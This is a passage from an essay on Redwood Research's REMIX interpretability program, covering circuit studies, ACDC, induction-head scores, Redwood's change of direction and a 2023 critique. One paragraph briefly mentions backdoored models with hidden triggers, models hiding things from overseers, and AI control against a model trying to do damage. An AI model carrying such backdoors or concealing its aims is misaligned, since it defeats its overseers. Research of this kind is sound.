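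Four of the last MLP layers, the components that the IOI explanation had left out, had the biggest direct effects on the output. But an MLP layer works on one position at a time, so it can't directly access the start year at an earlier position. Hanna and colleagues traced the MLPs' inputs back and found seven attention heads that brought the year forward.

They then worked out which words each component's output made more likely. The heads they examined mostly boosted the start year itself, such as "32", in effect passing it on. Two of the MLP layers boosted later years. A third boosted roughly the first 50 years after the start year, presumably because wars and dynasties rarely last longer.

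To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the real start year and gave the rest of the model 01. The score fell only to 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they did the reverse, it fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. The same circuit was active in some other tasks that involve comparing numbers. They concluded that the model had something between a memorized list of answers and a general ability to compute "greater than".

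This is a good result for two newcomers, and the sort Redwood had hoped for. It is also streetlight interpretability in Shlegeris's sense, because they built the task around a rule that anyone can state in a sentence, and every test sentence followed one template.

Redwood had planned to require causal scrubbing for serious work, but the published test of this circuit used path patching, a simpler special case of causal scrubbing (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, 2023). Path patching tests which routes through the model matter, without requiring the researcher to specify what each part computes. So the 89% supports the claim that these heads and MLPs account for most of the model's performance on the task. The claim that the heads pass along the start year rests on other evidence, mainly where the heads attend and which words their outputs favor.

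### Automating the search

The other paper clearly linked to REMIX is *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Arthur Conmy and four colleagues wrote in its acknowledgements that the work "would not have been possible" without Redwood's support through REMIX. They explicitly date only Oliver Hayman's early prototype to the program, so the paper is better described as a project REMIX supported than as one participants completed there.

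Conmy and colleagues noticed that circuit researchers kept following the same three steps. They chose a behavior and a way to measure it, decided what to count as a part of the model, and then ran many patching experiments to discard the parts that didn't matter. Their algorithm, ACDC, automates the third step, which takes the most labor. It starts at the output and works backward, cutting one connection at a time, and restores a connection only if cutting it changes the model's predictions by at least a chosen threshold.

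One of the test cases was the year-comparison circuit, which also came from a REMIX project. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2-small. These included all five types of component in the circuit, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC's results depended heavily on the settings and the choice of measure. It also tended to miss components that make the model worse at the task, like the negative name mover heads in IOI, because it searched for components that keep performance up. The circuits it was tested against were worked out by people and had their own mistakes and omissions. ACDC could save a researcher weeks of patching, but a person still had to pick the behavior and work out what the surviving parts were doing.

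Two other papers from spring 2023 are easy to mistake for REMIX projects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did their work at Redwood, and one of the four, Chris MacLeod, helped develop the REMIX curriculum, but their paper does not mention the program. In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues thank Redwood for access to REMIX materials, but this does not mean they took part in the program.

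Two papers is not many for a program that planned for roughly 8 to 16 groups. But Redwood left a lot of its research from this period unpublished, so other groups may also have had results.

### The scores that worried Redwood

Meanwhile, Redwood's own researchers were discouraged because established explanations scored poorly in their tests. The clearest case was the explanation of induction heads, which scored 35% under causal scrubbing and 86% after it was revised.

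Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied similar questions using path patching and a stricter measure. They used a two-layer model without MLPs and text from 100,000 web pages. On their scale, 0% is as bad as assuming the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means matching the original model's loss on every example.

They split the standard explanation into three claims, about what the head searches for, how it finds the place and what it copies. Tested separately, these claims scored between 49% and 64%. Tested together, they scored 28.2%. The team then added what was missing, a piece at a time:

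| Explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Also counts what first-layer heads add about the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also lets the heads match on several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also lets one head repeat words that tend to recur | 73.5% |

The last addition came from looking at individual examples. One of the two induction heads also did what the team called "parroting". If a word like "Newport" had appeared earlier, the head made it more likely to appear again, whether or not there was a pattern to continue.

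These numbers are lower than the causal scrubbing ones probably in part because errors could not cancel. One passage mentioned "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". The full model wrongly predicted "Folk" the second time. The patched model was worse at induction, so it had a lower loss on "Jazz". Averaging the losses would count that in the explanation's favor, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues counted any change in loss as something the explanation had failed to capture.

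Redwood's disappointment is understandable, because induction heads were among the best-understood mechanisms in any language model, and this model was about as small as any that researchers would study. Even so, the textbook account covered only about a third of what the heads did. Researchers could raise the score only by adding exceptions and extra functions until the explanation was no longer very simple. The 89% score for comparing years is much higher, but that test covered one narrow question in one sentence template, while the induction heads were tested on ordinary web text.

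Greenblatt says the team felt "gaslit somewhat by the literature", which had given them the impression that researchers understood more than they did. He adds that this may have been the team's own fault for not reading the papers carefully enough.

### Redwood changes its mind

Shlegeris and Greenblatt disagree slightly about when they lost confidence. Greenblatt says they were "already much more pessimistic" before REMIX. Shlegeris remembers becoming much more skeptical during the participants' week off in about December 2022, when he walked around alone in the classroom asking himself whether mechanistic interpretability made sense and whether it was worth so much of Redwood's effort.

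The two recollections are consistent if Greenblatt means the main January group. Both men were speaking years later, so their memory of the exact order may be unreliable. Either way, the people directing the research probably had serious doubts about it when most participants arrived.

The scores were one reason, and Greenblatt's messy results on "is" versus "was" were another. The third concerned what interpretability was for. Redwood's staff tried to list problems that nobody could solve without looking inside a model, then asked what the first research project on each should be. Often that project didn't involve explanations a person could understand. Most specific problems seemed to have an easier solution.

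Greenblatt thinks later work supports this. In "auditing games", researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere try to discover something that a colleague has hidden in a model's training. He says that so far it has been enough to notice that certain individual features are active, without any detailed account of how the model works. This is decent evidence about the problems people have set themselves, but weaker evidence about Redwood's original worry, a model that is actively hiding something from everyone.

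In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage over studying its behavior. One project tried to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The team began with sophisticated methods, some related to causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple ones did better. Later that year Redwood moved to what it calls AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing serious damage even if it is trying to.

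Shlegeris says of the interpretability period that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". He and Greenblatt put much of the blame on themselves rather than on the field. Greenblatt thinks they weren't very good researchers yet and were too attached to finding "one method to rule them all". Shlegeris says that if they were going to do interpretability, they should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at lots of things and reporting whatever was interesting.

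REMIX was closer to that than most of Redwood's work, since the plan was to have dozens of people look at many different behaviors, but the insistence on causal scrubbing worked against it. Shlegeris says he now thinks interpretability research may be worth doing for reasons other than the ones he started with.

### The 2023 critique

Omega's post, published at the end of March 2023, covered Redwood as a whole: its funding, research output, management and culture. Several people spent a combined total of at least 50 hours on the post, and they showed Redwood a draft before publishing it.

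They made two main complaints about REMIX. They had gathered from conversations that many projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways more experienced supervisors would have foreseen. They also understood that Redwood did not plan to continue this research beyond the next six months, and asked whether the program had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

The first complaint is hearsay, and Omega did not say how many participants the contributors had spoken to or which projects had failed. But it is plausible given how few staff Redwood had. Omega put the research team at 15 people at its peak, including those on work trials, and at 10 by the time of the post. Supervising 8 to 16 groups of beginners would have occupied a large share of the team. An intern supervised the year-comparison project and that worked well, but few interns can have had experience of the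 IOI study.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has dealt with the same shortage differently. His 2025 program selects applicants by having them do a research task, then narrows a group of about 32 people to about 8. Redwood used programming tests and interviews to predict who would be good at research, whereas Nanda sees some of each applicant's research first. The second cut also lets him spend most of his time on the few people who have done best, but the other 24 or so get only the early part of the program. REMIX, as Redwood planned it, would have given everyone the whole month, which is kinder but leaves supervisors less time for each person.

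The second complaint is better supported, since Shlegeris and Greenblatt's own account confirms that Redwood was already changing direction. The program may still have been reasonable when Redwood announced it, because an organization can test a research direction and then drop it. It is harder to defend bringing in dozens of people before Redwood knew whether the direction was worth pursuing, when a handful might have been enough to find out.

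In the comments, Omega estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone on scaling up projects, citing REMIX as the example, before Redwood had a clear research agenda it was confident in. The figure covers other projects too, and Omega gave no breakdown. Omega put Redwood's funding for its own operations at about $14 million, so even if Redwood had spent it all, these projects together would have cost roughly $3.5–4.2 million. Omega also allowed that growing early had been easier to defend before the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Until then, many people in effective altruism believed there was more money than good projects to fund. Redwood published its call for applications about two weeks before the collapse.

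Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied to the post and called trying to grow too quickly Redwood's most important error so far, and an unforced one. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had raised concerns about it with him several times. Thomas had gone ahead because the field was so confusing that waiting for a clear plan might have meant learning more slowly and giving fewer people a chance to contribute, but he now thought this was wrong.

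Thomas never mentioned REMIX and mostly described the effect on people who worked at Redwood, so it would be a stretch to read his reply as an admission that the program failed. Still, his reason for growing early sounds a lot like the case for REMIX, and the mistake he described, expanding before Redwood knew exactly what kind of research it wanted, is the one Omega accused it of. He stood by causal scrubbing, which he considered Redwood's most significant work so far and substantially more important than the IOI study.

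### Hiring

The best evidence in favor of Redwood's training programs came from Beth Barnes in the same comment thread. Barnes ran ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. She wrote that Redwood's community building had been "our biggest single source for hiring" and had brought ARC Evals three employees and two people on work trials.

Barnes acknowledged that she was not impartial, since she was socially very close to Redwood. But she is unlikely to have miscounted her own staff, and five people is a lot for a small organization.

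It is unclear how much credit REMIX deserves for this. Barnes was counting people from MLAB, people from REMIX, and people who had applied to Redwood or worked there. MLAB had run twice by then and had trained far more people than ARC Evals could have hired, while REMIX had finished a couple of months earlier at most. Anywhere from none to all five of the people she counted could have come through REMIX. Her praise for the teaching was about MLAB, which she had taken herself.
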